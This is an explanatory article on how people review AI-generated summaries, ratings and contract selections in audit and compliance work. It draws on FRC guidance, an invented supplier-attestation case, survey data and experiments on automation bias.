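# Human review of AI recommendations in audit work

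## What the tools do and what the reviewer is there to catch

Human review of AI recommendations means that a person, the reviewer, checks an AI tool's output before anyone acts on it. In audit work the output is usually a summary of a document, a score for it, or a list of items that deserve attention. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines a "human in the loop" more broadly, as anyone who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it runs. That includes the reviewer and also the colleague who typed the tool's instructions.

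In an audit of financial statements, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to sway someone who relies on the accounts. Internal auditors work for the company itself, or for a contractor it hires, and test its controls, the routine steps meant to prevent or detect errors, such as a second signature on large payments. Compliance reviewers mostly read documents that other people have written. A company asks its suppliers for evidence that they keep data safe or run lawful factories, and receives documents such as security attestations, supplier audits and inspection reports. The reviewer seldom has access to the systems or factories these documents describe, so if something in a document doesn't reach the reviewer, it is hard to recover by other means.

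These teams also have a great deal to read. Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026) surveyed 1,465 IT and security practitioners, whose organizations had an average of 2,643 outside suppliers and partners and assessed 36% of them. Two in five had a backlog. Ponemon did the research for ProcessUnity, which sells software for this work and has some interest in the backlog looking large, but even a much smaller backlog would explain why these teams want help.

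### Summarising, rating and choosing

One kind of tool summarises long documents. In supplier reviews, according to the software company Wolters Kluwer (2026), these are typically policies, certifications, audit findings, contracts and penetration test reports (records of an authorised attempt to break into a system). The company says the tool condenses this material, compares a supplier's answers with earlier ones and flags gaps for a person to examine. It adds that reading every document in full is rarely the best use of an experienced analyst's time. That may well be right for most documents, but it is hard to tell from a summary which ones need a full reading, because the reader cannot see what was left out.

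A rating tool assigns a score, grade or risk rank to a report, contract or control. The rating leaves out much more detail than a summary does, and the reviewer may not see the reasons for it.

AI can also choose which items a person looks at. The FRC guidance describes a tool that does this in financial audits. A language model searches a company's sales contracts for signs that revenue might be misstated, such as refund terms or contingent payments. A separate component calculates a risk score for each contract, and the auditor tests those that score above a threshold. The threshold turns the ratings into a selection, so the auditor doesn't see the contracts below it and has no summary or grade to question.

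Two firms, each describing services it sells, report the same functions spread over many small steps. The accounting firm PKF, writing on Mondaq, lists tools that pick out unusual transactions, pull data from contracts and invoices, and look up accounting standards. In internal audit, the consultancy Riveron uses different AI agents at different points of control testing, and its staff review every test result before it enters the workpaper, the auditor's record of what was done and found.

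### How widely audit teams use them

The research company Gartner (2026) polled 161 chief audit executives in May 2026, and 93% reported some use of AI in their departments. About half described individual, ad hoc use, and only 15% had defined, organised uses for it.

The clearest current figures on summarising come from Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026). Among professionals who used generative AI, 57% in tax and accounting and 86% in corporate risk and fraud used it to summarise documents. The shares of all staff are lower, and many people in tax and accounting do no audit work. Thomson Reuters paid for the survey and sells AI tools to the professions surveyed.

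The use of AI for rating is harder to measure because the surveys combine it with other tasks. In a webinar poll of 743 audit professionals, Gartner (2026) found that 60% used AI to draft "audit issues, ratings, or reports", a category that includes people who use it to draft reports but not to rate anything. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 71% of AI users in risk and fraud applied it to "risk assessment & reporting", which is also too broad to isolate rating. The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, and the software vendor AuditBoard surveyed senior audit leaders in North America in late 2025. Of these, 25% reported extensive use of AI in risk assessment and another 39% occasional use, but only some of that work produces a score.

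On supplier reviews, KPMG's *Achieving resilience in third-party risk management* (2026) reports the firm's own 2025 survey of 851 people. It observes that companies typically automate separate tasks such as due diligence and risk rating, but gives no separate figure for risk rating. Between 50% and 58% of respondents said they used AI, and only 22% found it very effective. KPMG reported this sober result although it sells AI-assisted supplier reviews. Ponemon puts full or partial AI adoption in the same field at 44%.

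These figures are probably too high. Gartner ran and paid for its own polls, and Going Concern's *Audit Leaders Currently in the “Throw AI at the Wall* points out that the 743 respondents were attending a webinar on how to use AI in audit. In 2024, Accounting Today's *PCAOB explores generative AI* cited an earlier Gartner survey that reported rating separately. In that survey, 8% used or planned to use the technology to determine audit ratings, compared with 47% for summarising documents. That survey is too old to describe current practice, and the newer ones give no figure for rating alone, so they cannot show whether the gap has closed.

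### One report, from arrival to sign-off

An invented case illustrates the reviewer's role. Brightwell Payroll runs the payroll for a chain of shops. Each year it sends the chain an 80-page security attestation, in which an independent accounting firm describes Brightwell's security controls and the results of testing them.

The report arrives through a supplier portal. Software converts the file to text, cuts it into passages and gives each passage a reference number. The reviewer then sees one line in a queue, with the supplier's name, the type of document and the period it covers. She can correct that line, or send the document back if it covers the wrong year or lacks an appendix. She can't tell from the queue whether the conversion has lost a scanned table.

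The tool then writes a summary of a few sentences, each with a reference to the passage it is based on. She can open those passages, edit the summary, request a new one or write her own.

The tool then produces a rating by searching the text for a fixed set of risk indicators and adding up points for the ones it finds. It displays "Low: 35 out of 100". She also sees which indicators contributed, because the designers of this tool chose to display them. She can override the label if she gives a written reason, but she can't change the points or the cut-off. A central team set those months earlier, and she can only tell that team that the ratings look wrong.

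The rating also determines who reviews the case. At this company, a case with a total of 40 or more is escalated, or passed to another person, in this case a security specialist who reads the full report. Anything lower stays with the general reviewer, who looks at it quickly. She can escalate a low-rated case by hand, but will do so only if something prompts her to.

The manager who renews Brightwell's contract gives the final sign-off. He sees the approved summary, the rating and the reviewer's name, but not the 80-page source. He can refuse or ask questions, but he has no particular reason to fetch the source. The general reviewer is therefore the last person likely to open it, and she may not do so when the case is rated low.

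### Faults in the output

The FRC guidance sorts the faults of language-model output into five types: invented information, left-out information, distorted information, faulty reasoning, and inconsistency, either within the output or with earlier outputs. They are not equally easy to see. Suppose that the findings in Brightwell's report boil down to this:

> The auditor tested 61 controls between January and December 2025. Two had exceptions. One new employee completed security training eleven days late, and two former employees could still log in for nine days after they left. Brightwell has corrected both problems. This report does not cover the subcontractor-owned data centre that stores customers' payroll files.

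The tool produces this summary:

An independent auditor tested 61 of Brightwell's security controls across 2025 and found exceptions in two: one new employee completed security training late, and two former employees could still log in for nine days. Brightwell has corrected both.

Every statement in the summary is true. A conscientious reviewer who checks each reference will find a passage that supports it, and she will finish more confident than she began. But the summary doesn't mention that the report excludes the subcontractor that holds the shop workers' salaries and bank details. Auditors call this exclusion a carve-out and usually respond by asking for a separate report on the subcontractor, but nobody will ask for one here.

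Each of the other faults would have given her words in the summary to check. Had the tool invented a security certificate for Brightwell, she could have looked for the passage behind the claim and found none. Had it said that the leavers lost their access "promptly", she could have found the distortion by reading the passage about the nine days. She could have spotted faulty reasoning ("59 of 61 controls had no exceptions, so customers' data is safe") if she knew what a control test can prove. An inconsistency, with two exceptions in the first line and none in the last, would have taken only careful reading to find. Left-out information gives her no words to check, so she has to start from the report itself or from her own idea of what such a report should contain. A reviewer who has read fifty attestations may well wonder why the summary doesn't mention subcontractors, but a newcomer probably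 won't.

Reviewers can miss even visible faults. PKF's staff found AI answers that cited non-existent standards and made-up paragraph references, and the firm warns that less experienced staff may not know enough to recognise such errors. It also describes answers that are technically correct but under the wrong set of accounting rules, which can happen when the user does not name the right one. Instructions also affect what a tool leaves out. In the FRC's example, a tool told only to summarise a complex document may shorten every part by about the same amount, although some parts matter far more to the audit than others.

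Ratings can go wrong in all these ways, and also because people can choose the weights and the threshold badly. Suppose the central team gave 15 points to any supplier that holds personal data, 10 to each exception and 25 to a carve-out that involves customers' data. Brightwell should score 15 + (2 × 10) + 25 = 60, which is above the cut-off of 40. The tool missed the carve-out and gave it 35.

But a tool that found the carve-out could have produced the same label. If the team had thought carve-outs trivial and given them 2 points, the total would be 37, which is still low. If the team had set sensible weights but put the cut-off at 65, then 60 would count as low. The reviewer sees "Low" in each case. A missed passage affects one report, and the reviewer can find it by reading that report. A bad weight or cut-off distorts the rating of every supplier with the same features, and a reviewer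 who takes cases one at a time could treat each odd result as a one-off for months.

### What the reviewer can get wrong

The reviewer can also fail, and one recognized way is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept machine output without enough checking. An internal auditor shows it when she finds that the first few "control effective" results are right and then approves the next forty without opening the evidence.

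A *commission error* occurs when someone follows incorrect machine output. In a financial audit, for example, the tool might label a sales contract as having no refund clause when there is one on page nine. The auditor then copies the label into the workpaper and accepts the revenue in full.

An *omission error* means missing a problem because the machine did not point to it. The FRC guidance gives an example, although it does not use the term. An auditor has a tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises the lease sections. He mistakes the output for a complete summary of the contracts, looks no further, and misses obligations for which the company may need to set money aside in its accounts.

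An omission error is a mistake by the reviewer and is easily confused with left-out information, which is a fault in the tool's output. Either can occur without the other. The summary leaves out Brightwell's data centre, but a reviewer who opens the report and finds the carve-out has made no error. The lease tool left out nothing it was meant to find, but the auditor still made an omission error.

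*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite of automation bias, in that a person gives advice less weight because it comes from a machine. Suppose a bank's management estimates its expected loan losses at £3.2 million and the audit firm's model estimates them at £4.1 million. The auditor accepts management's figure, though she would have challenged it if a human valuation specialist had given her the higher number. A review process designed only to catch automation bias will miss this, because her decision looks like independent judgement on paper.

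Auditing standards instead require *professional scepticism*, a questioning attitude and a critical assessment of the evidence. An internal auditor exercises it when he notices that a manager approved twelve monthly reconciliations within the same minute, and asks for the system log before he accepts that anyone read them. Scepticism applies equally to machines and people, so the sceptical auditor at the bank would ask what evidence supports the model's £4.1 million and what supports management's £3.2 million.

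## Deciding how closely a person must check each output

Review depth is how much of the underlying material, from none to all of it, the reviewer examines before she accepts the tool's output. It largely determines which faults she can find. In the Brightwell case, a reviewer who opened every passage the summary cited would still have approved it, because the carve-out was on a page the summary didn't cite.

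### Five depths of review

The most thorough option is to redo the work. For Brightwell, the reviewer would read all 80 pages, write her own summary or judge the risk herself, and compare her result with the tool's. This takes longer than working without a tool because she also has to make the comparison. But it gives her a chance to find every kind of fault, including a badly weighted rating, as long as she judges the risk without using the central team's points.

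A reviewer can also redo only the part most likely to go wrong. The FRC guidance suggests that an auditor reviewing an AI-generated list of risks might identify risks herself and compare the two lists. In a supplier review, she could write down the subjects a payroll company's attestation should cover. If subcontractors are on her list but not in the AI's summary, she can check whether the report covers them.

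If she reads the source beside the output, she still has to read 80 pages, but she doesn't write a second summary. She can find left-out information, because the carve-out is on one of those pages. She may still overlook it more easily than if she had redone the work, since she already has the tool's account in mind. With a rating, she can see that the tool missed a passage, but she won't question the weights if she accepts the points as given.

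Checking only the cited passages takes much less time, since Brightwell's short summary might cite only three or four pages. The reviewer can find inventions and most distortions this way. She can't find omissions, and she may miss a distortion if the relevant context is elsewhere. Suppose that, according to page 40, Brightwell has corrected both problems, but according to page 71, the auditor didn't test the corrections. The summary cites page 40, the passage supports it, and she approves a claim that only Brightwell has vouched for.

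A team can instead read the full source for a sample of the outputs. If it reads one report in ten, the reading falls to an average of eight pages per report. Checking a sample corrects errors only in the sampled reports, so it is mainly useful for measuring the tool's accuracy. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the tolerance they will accept.

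The number of reports checked matters more than their share of the total. If the team reads 60 randomly chosen reports and finds no serious errors, the tool could still be making serious errors in about 5% of reports, because a tool with that error rate would produce 60 clean reports about one time in twenty. After 300 clean reports, this upper limit falls to about 1%. Dividing three by the number of reports checked gives the approximate limit. These limits assume that the readers notice every serious error, which the team can test by deliberately placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the queue.

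The lightest option is to check only escalated cases, such as those with a score of 40 or more. The workload depends on how many cases qualify. A specialist who reads those reports in full can find any fault in them, but she never sees a case that the tool wrongly failed to escalate. Brightwell should have scored 60, but the tool gave it 35, so it never reached the specialist who would have found the mistake.

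### The FRC's three risks and four kinds of mitigation

The FRC wrote its guidance for the central teams in audit firms that build AI tools and write the methods for using them. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the working group included representatives of eight audit firms, and the guidance is meant to codify good practice already in use. The guidance sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories.

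*Deficient output* is the risk that the output itself is wrong. The error may come from the model or from another component, such as the software that converts scanned pages to text. Small errors can grow as one component passes its results to the next. The auditor may also have supplied bad material, such as last year's memo with outdated facts.

*Misuse of output* is the risk that an auditor misreads sound output or uses it for the wrong purpose. The auditor who mistook a summary of lease clauses for a summary of whole contracts did this, as does an auditor who treats an AI risk assessment as a conclusion when the firm intended it only to inform her judgement.

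The risk of *non-compliant methodology* is that the firm's own rules permit a use of the tool that doesn't meet auditing standards. For example, an AI procedure may cover every transaction in a year but establish less about each one than a detailed test of a sample would. A firm that treats the two as equal overstates its evidence. The reviewer can do little about this, because the audit would fall short even if she checked every output perfectly.

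The guidance groups the mitigations under four headings:

- **System design and development** covers how the firm builds the tool. It might split a task into smaller steps, require a citation for every statement, or have a second model criticise the work of the one before.
- **Certification** is the firm's process for evaluating and testing a tool for a particular use.
- **Staff education and governance** covers training, and rules on when and how staff may use the tool.
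- **Human in the loop review and oversight** covers people's checks on the final output and, where a tool works through many steps by itself, on intermediate results.

A firm can do more in one area and less in another, so testing can justify lighter review. The FRC accepts that review may be less extensive if a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it than if the tool often goes wrong.

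The firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so good results on board minutes don't justify a lighter check of supplier attestations. The tests should include unusual cases and known weaknesses as well as typical documents. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing gives less confidence because it didn't cover those prompts, so the review may need to be more extensive. The firm may also have to certify the tool again after an update, a change of use or a run of bad results.

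How closely people will check a tool's output also affects how many errors a firm will accept when testing it. A firm that expects auditors to read the whole source can certify a weaker tool. If it decides two years later that the tool has worked well and auditors can stop reading the source, it can't rely on the old certificate and has to test the tool again against a stricter limit.

The FRC doesn't say how strict that limit should be. It leaves the amount of testing, the tolerance for errors and the depth of review to professional judgement. A single number would be hard to defend because uses of AI differ so much, but without one, two firms with the same test results could review outputs to very different depths and both claim to follow the guidance.

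Practitioners interviewed for *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the English accountants' professional body, found the guidance useful but identified several gaps. Ian Pay of ICAEW notes that it assumes firms have teams of technology and methodology specialists, which smaller ones don't. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology faculty board, wanted advice on what to ask vendors. A small firm that buys a tool and can't test it on its own kind of work has no good grounds for checking its output less closely. Clark also complains that automation bias gets a single paragraph, though the guidance mentions it briefly in several other places.

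### Board minutes: the auditor still reads everything

The FRC illustrates its approach with two hypothetical tools. One summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, which auditors read to understand the business and spot risks. The tool splits the minutes into numbered passages. A language model then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all of them, and combines the results. The firm prompts the model to follow the headings of the minutes, to include a matter if in doubt, and to cite a passage for everything it includes.

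The auditor must then read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She checks the cited passages more closely where the summary conflicts with what she already knew about the company or affects her assessment of risk. The guidance suggests that the reviewer be someone on the team who understands the company.

The net time saving could easily be small. Suppose a company's board produced 180 pages of minutes. Without the tool, the auditor reads them, goes back to the parts that matter and writes notes. With the tool, she still reads all 180 pages, but she also reads the summary and compares the two before going back to the parts that matter. She may find those parts faster and write fewer notes, but the comparison is extra work. The FRC says that the tool makes the work more efficient by focusing the auditor's time on the most relevant areas, but it gives no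 timings.

The case for better quality is stronger. A dispute with a customer might take up one line in February's minutes, another in June's and another in November's. A person who reads the minutes over several days could miss the connection, and the step that looks for themes across meetings might find it.

The auditor is reading the minutes partly to find what the tool left out of its summary. She could save much more time by using the summary to skim them, but that would defeat the purpose because the summary directs her to what the tool included.

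The FRC's hypothetical firm considers no longer having the auditor read the minutes in full. It reasons that a more complex system might, in theory, produce summaries good enough for a lighter check, but decides that current models may not be consistent enough and that having the auditor read the minutes is a more efficient way to get the confidence it needs. This was the FRC's judgement in March 2026, and the example includes no test data to support it.

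### Contract scores: nobody checks each classification

The other example is the tool that scores sales contracts and passes those above a threshold to the auditor for testing. Some of its risk indicators are facts, such as whether a contract exceeds a certain length, while others require judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. The model extracts the relevant text and evaluates the harder indicators, and the auditor can see which indicators each contract had.

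The firm doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool classified each contract correctly. The auditor checks only that the overall result fits her understanding of the company. She examines the selected contracts in detail, so she will discover any harmless ones, after wasting some time on them. She doesn't open contracts with low scores, so this examination won't reveal risky ones among them.

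Suppose 100 of 1,000 contracts are risky, and the tool selects 120 contracts, 80 of them risky. By checking those 120, the auditor can find the 40 false alarms but not the 20 risky contracts among the 880 that the tool passed over. If she also read 88 of those 880, chosen at random, she would find two of the 20 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding none.

The FRC's firm doesn't require such a sample. It relies on testing the tool before release, on other audit work on revenue, and on auditors to watch for signs that the tool is making mistakes. For example, an auditor might notice that a selected contract refers to a side agreement that also covers several unselected contracts.

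The design is easier to defend when compared with the alternative. An auditor who picks 120 contracts by hand also leaves 880 unread. If she would have picked only 50 of the risky ones, the tool's 80 is an improvement despite the 20 it missed. The FRC argues more generally that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output if the procedure as a whole still leaves less risk in the audit than the alternatives would. To use this argument, a firm has to know roughly how well both methods work. The FRC's firm does compare the tool with other ways of choosing a sample.

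The FRC also reasons that, because people don't correct the classifications by default, the tool's performance in testing is a good guide to its performance in use. That holds only if the contracts in use resemble those in the tests. The firm tries to ensure this by testing the tool on contracts from different sectors and setting criteria for which audits may use it. A client that agrees its refund terms by email would still be a problem, because the terms wouldn't be in the contracts.

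A firm that is unsure of the model's accuracy can lower the threshold. The tool will then select more contracts and miss fewer risky ones, but the auditor will have more to test.

### Whether a model can tell when it is unsure

The contract tool's prompts also tell the model to escalate individual judgements to a person when it isn't confident about what to extract or how to evaluate it. To support this, the FRC's firm chooses a relatively reliable model, includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts in testing to see whether the model escalates them, and gives auditors criteria for deciding the cases they receive.

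Yet in the board-minutes example, the firm warns staff during training that the tool tends to sound confident even when it is wrong. If the contract model has the same tendency, it will escalate too few cases.

The firm needs a model that is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. About 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident. For escalation, the firm also needs to know what share of the model's errors are among the cases it escalates. If two tools each classify 1,000 contracts, make 50 errors and escalate 60 cases, one tool's escalated cases might include 40 of its errors and the other's only 10. The auditor can't tell which tool is better unless someone also checks cases the tools didn't escalate.

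Tests with ambiguous contracts can't show that the model will escalate every output a person needs to check, because they contain only the kinds of doubt that the testers thought of. If the conversion software drops a scanned page with a refund clause on it, the model is unlikely to signal doubt, because it never received the page. Escalation also doesn't help if the firm chose the wrong indicators, weights or threshold. The FRC lists escalation as a mitigation only for errors of extraction and evaluation.

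The guidance contains no measurements of calibration for any model, so a firm that wants to rely on a tool's escalations should test them on its own documents. The firm could ask experienced auditors to classify 300 contracts without seeing the tool's results, run the tool on the same contracts, and count how many of its errors the tool escalated. Results from another kind of document or an earlier version of the model may not carry over.

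A firm can also detect doubt without relying on the model's own report of it, for example by running the same task several times and escalating cases where the answers differ. This won't expose an error that the model makes every time. Computer Weekly describes a tool for analysing responses to public consultations that uses a majority vote to assign each response to a theme. Its developers chose to concentrate scarce staff time on having people check the list of themes first. The same approach makes sense for the contract tool, since a bad indicator, like a bad theme, affects every item.

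A team could also use fixed rules, such as escalating every report that has scanned pages or a missing appendix, and every supplier that holds personal data. The last rule would have sent Brightwell to the specialist, whatever its score. Rules like these send people some cases that turn out to be fine, but they still apply when the model's output is wrong and its confidence score is high.

### How organisations check these tools in practice

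Few of the organisations that use AI on compliance material publish an error rate, and some don't say who checks the output.

In May 2026 HHS, the US health department, announced that it was using AI to analyse at least five years of *single audits* from all 50 states. Any organisation outside the federal government that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year must have a single audit, which covers its accounts and its compliance with the rules of the programmes that fund it. HHS is looking for late audits and for weaknesses that grantees have failed to fix year after year. Grantees that don't resolve these problems could have payments withheld, costs disallowed or funding terminated.

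HHS didn't say in its announcement who checks the tool's findings or give an error rate. Associated Press' *The Trump administration expands its use of AI* (2026) reports that the department uses ChatGPT and other tools. When the reporter asked about safeguards against AI mistakes, Gustav Chiarello, the official in charge, replied that officials were evaluating public reports, not uncovering new information.

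Because the source material is public, a state can look up the audit and dispute a mistake, but the mistake can still happen. To find a weakness that has lasted five years, a person or tool has to decide whether findings with different numbers and wording describe the same problem. If a tool wrongly links two findings, a new problem looks like an old one that the state ignored. A mistake could also harm organisations that had no part in the audit. According to a commentary for hospitals in the National Law Review, findings against a state Medicaid agency can affect the hospitals it funds, and hospitals had no chance to examine the AI's methodology beforehand.

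HHS has another tool for the same kind of document, and its role is clearer. *AI Audit Resolution Assistant*, an entry in the department's inventory of AI uses, describes a system for auditors at HRSA, an agency within the department. The system summarises audit findings and recommendations, answers auditors' questions about them, and helps produce the letters that formally close them. HRSA used public audit data to evaluate the system's accuracy, but the entry doesn't give the result. According to an earlier version of the entry, the agency would measure success by the increase in the number of audits assigned to each auditor, which would also rise if auditors checked less.

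The UK's Government Internal Audit Agency audits 15 departments and more than 120 other public bodies. *Government Internal Audit Agency's technology gets to the point* describes its Insights Engine, which summarises and compares large collections of documents. One person used it to review 102 annual opinion reports, but that count doesn't establish how accurate the summaries were. HM Treasury's *Government Internal Audit Agency* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, lists two related tools that draft audit reports and identify possible risks.

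Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, is much more cautious. Its *Survey Summarisation Tool*, a record published in July 2026, describes a pilot that uses GPT-5 mini to summarise free-text comments from parents and from learners at further education and skills providers. The tool also picks out themes and flags possible safeguarding concerns. Survey responses differ from compliance reports, but inspectors use them as evidence in the same way. An inspector still reads every response. During the pilot, the lead inspector doesn't see the tool's output. A separate quality assurance inspector reads the responses before using the tool and keeps the results out of the inspection.

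Ofsted's explanation of the benefit also applies to the board-minutes example. Inspectors now skim the responses on the first day and often analyse them more closely outside core hours. Ofsted expects the tool to give inspectors the main themes early enough to follow up while they are still at the school. The benefit is mostly this earlier access, and total hours may not fall much if inspectors still read everything.

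Ofsted also names the omission error as a risk, where an inspector may give less weight to a comment because the tool didn't draw attention to it. It has tested the tool on invented, real and specially combined sets of responses. It reports that the themes did not always reflect the diversity of the comments and that changing the prompts improved this, but it doesn't publish an error rate.

Private firms describe their checks too, usually in marketing material. Simmons & Simmons' *Case study* (2026) explains how the law firm uses a language model to identify, summarise and tag the legal obligations of financial institutions. Its lawyers check all the output. But a lawyer can check every summary by reading only the passages it cites, so this doesn't show how much of the source the lawyers read. The firm doesn't publish an error rate.

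### Measured errors in summaries and ratings

Firms cannot easily use test results to justify lighter review, because there are no published figures for an outsider to compare those results with. The available measurements come from fields related to auditing and need careful interpretation.

In one example of automated rating, *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (2026) trained language models to recognise "perfect" content in discharge summaries, the documents a hospital writes when a patient leaves, using data from 1,876 summaries that clinicians had graded. On summaries kept back for testing, the models reached F1 scores of 87% to 95%.

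An F1 score combines the share of items marked "perfect" that really were perfect with the share of perfect items that the model found. The combined score doesn't show which kind of error is more common. A model that found every perfect item could score 87% even if 23% of the items it marked "perfect" were not. In a compliance review, those would be the dangerous mistakes, because each gives a good grade to a poor report. A team that tests a rating tool should count wrong passes and wrong failures separately.

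The hospital project then applied the models to 107,000 summaries to track quality over time. Some wrong grades may do little harm for that purpose if the errors stay consistent from one period to the next. The same error rate could be far too high for a decision about one supplier.

A tool could agree with expert clinicians nine times in ten and still be inconsistent, giving the same document a different grade the next day. A team can test for this by running the same reports twice and counting how many cross the cut-off between runs. If Brightwell's report scores 35 on Monday and 45 on Tuesday, whether a specialist reads it depends on which day it was scored.

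Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, ran a pilot, reported by SecurityBrief UK, in which language models acted as customers and worked through companies' websites to check for designs that make things needlessly difficult. The models could do much of the work, but the regulator had to refine the prompts to make the results more consistent. The models also misread some webpages, so people still had to check the results for accuracy.

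The best-known regulatory test of AI summaries is too old to reflect current tools. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, had people and Llama 2, a model released in 2023, summarize public submissions. Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators' Jobs Easier, For Now* reports that the human summaries scored 61 out of 75. According to FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*, the regulator judged the model's summaries inferior and shelved the tool. Current models are much stronger, so the result is no longer a reason to reject them. The method is still useful because ASIC scored human work on the same scale. The people lost almost a fifth of the points, so a firm should measure how well its own staff do before it expects perfection from a tool.

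### Choosing a depth

Four facts about a case should decide how closely a person checks it.

How closely a person must check an output depends partly on the consequence of an error that gets through and whether someone can undo it in time. An auditor who tests a contract unnecessarily wastes an afternoon, but a clinic that wrongly loses a grant payment may have to lay off staff before anyone corrects the mistake.

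The number of cases matters as well as the tested error rate. The average organisation in Ponemon's survey assesses about 950 suppliers. If a tool makes a serious error in 1% of its reports, nine or ten of those suppliers will have a wrong summary or rating.

The last consideration is whether the reviewer could see the fault without reading the source. The MHRA's *Use of AI for GxP inspection responses* (2026), from the UK's medicines regulator, lists signs that a company hasn't properly checked the text it sends to inspectors, such as non-existent references, generic language, inconsistent terminology and a lack of detail about the company itself. An experienced reader can notice all of these in the text itself, but a fluent summary that omits one carve-out shows none of these signs, so the reviewer has to read the source to find the omission.

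How easily an error is noticed also depends on who is reading. Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Copilot Chat to review material that includes interview transcripts and physical observations. An inspector who walked through the hospital may immediately recognise a false description of a ward, while a colleague who wasn't there probably won't.

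The table combines the four. A serious error is one that would have changed the decision. The FRC sets no numerical limits, so the 1% and 5% are starting points for a firm to adjust. If a case falls between two rows, the deeper review is the safer choice.

| Consequence of a missed error | Can someone undo it in time? | Serious errors in testing | Is the fault visible without the full source? | Review depth | Example |
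|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, such as a penalty or exposed personal data | No | Over 5%, or unknown | Yes or no | Redo the work and compare | A new tool's list of grantees that should lose funding |
| Severe | No | Under 5% | No | Read the full source beside the output | The summary of Brightwell's attestation |
| Severe | No | Under 1% | Yes, in the cited passage | Check every cited passage, and read a random sample of sources in full | The expiry date of a factory's fire-safety certificate |
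| Moderate, because other work may catch it | Yes | Over 5%, or unknown | No | Read the full source beside the output | Board minutes, while the firm doubts the model's consistency |
| Moderate, because other work may catch it | Yes | Under 5% | No | Check escalated cases and a random sample of the rest | Choosing sales contracts for detailed testing |
| Minor, such as a short delay | Yes | Under 5% | Yes | Check escalated cases only | Sorting incoming reports by supplier and year |

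## How reviewers respond to machine output

The table of review depths assumes that reviewers will correct an error if they have the right page in front of them. In experiments, people often leave a machine's mistake in place even when the evidence against it is right beside it. Some also disregard correct output. A firm has to watch for both problems, because staff who are told only that they trust the tool too much may start to ignore it when they shouldn't.

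### Accepting wrong output

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece reviewed a grade of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A list told them which of the student's five answers were right. In about half the cases, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the rest, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave the exercise the grade she thought it deserved.

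The teachers only had to count the right answers. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so any difference beyond chance between the AI group and the colleague group came from what the teachers believed about the source.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the harsh 5 was 3 points off, and one who raised it to 7 was 1 point off. On average, teachers were 1.38 points off when the harsh grade came from a colleague and 1.58 when it came from the AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.50. The paper's headline figure of 22% is this 0.30 divided by 1.38.

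The 22% refers to the average size of the error that remained, not to how many fewer teachers corrected the grade. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction, but the average error would also grow if just as many teachers raised the grade and each raised it by less.

Both groups of teachers did rather badly. The harsh grade was 3 points too low, and on average the teachers removed a little over half of that error when they thought a colleague had given the grade, and a little under half when they thought an AI had.

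The remaining error was even larger with lenient grades, at 1.93 points for the colleague's grade and 1.81 for the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper says that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels, but they corrected them poorly under both. This half of the experiment matters more for supplier reviews, where the dangerous mistake is usually a lenient one, such as Brightwell's "Low: 35 out of 100". The comparison is loose, though, because a teacher may hesitate to give any student 2 out of 10, while a compliance reviewer has no such reason to spare a supplier.

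The researchers also asked the teachers what they thought of whoever had set the grade. They conclude that teachers let harsh AI grades stand largely because they saw the AI as competent. This explanation is shaky because the teachers answered after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, for both harsh and lenient grades, so it seems unlikely that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

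The teachers' general opinions of AI wouldn't have predicted the result either. Their willingness to let AI grade averaged about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet they corrected less of the error when a harsh grade came from an AI. An audit firm that asks its reviewers whether they trust a tool may therefore learn little about whether they check its output.

The experiment was simpler than real review. Each teacher saw one exercise with the right answers already marked, but no explanation from the AI or record of its past accuracy. Nobody's career or school place depended on the grade. Goulas and colleagues point out that the ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue of real work might make people rely more on the machine or prompt them to judge for themselves.

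Another experiment used a task much closer to audit work. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, put 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social-science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce the main results, look for errors and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT however they liked. The remaining "AI-led" teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

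Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could affect the paper's claims, for example by changing one of the main variables. Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant found 0.74, and AI-led teams found 0.23. The averages for minor errors were 1.00 without AI, 1.40 with an assistant and 0.69 for AI-led teams, though differences of this size could be due to chance.

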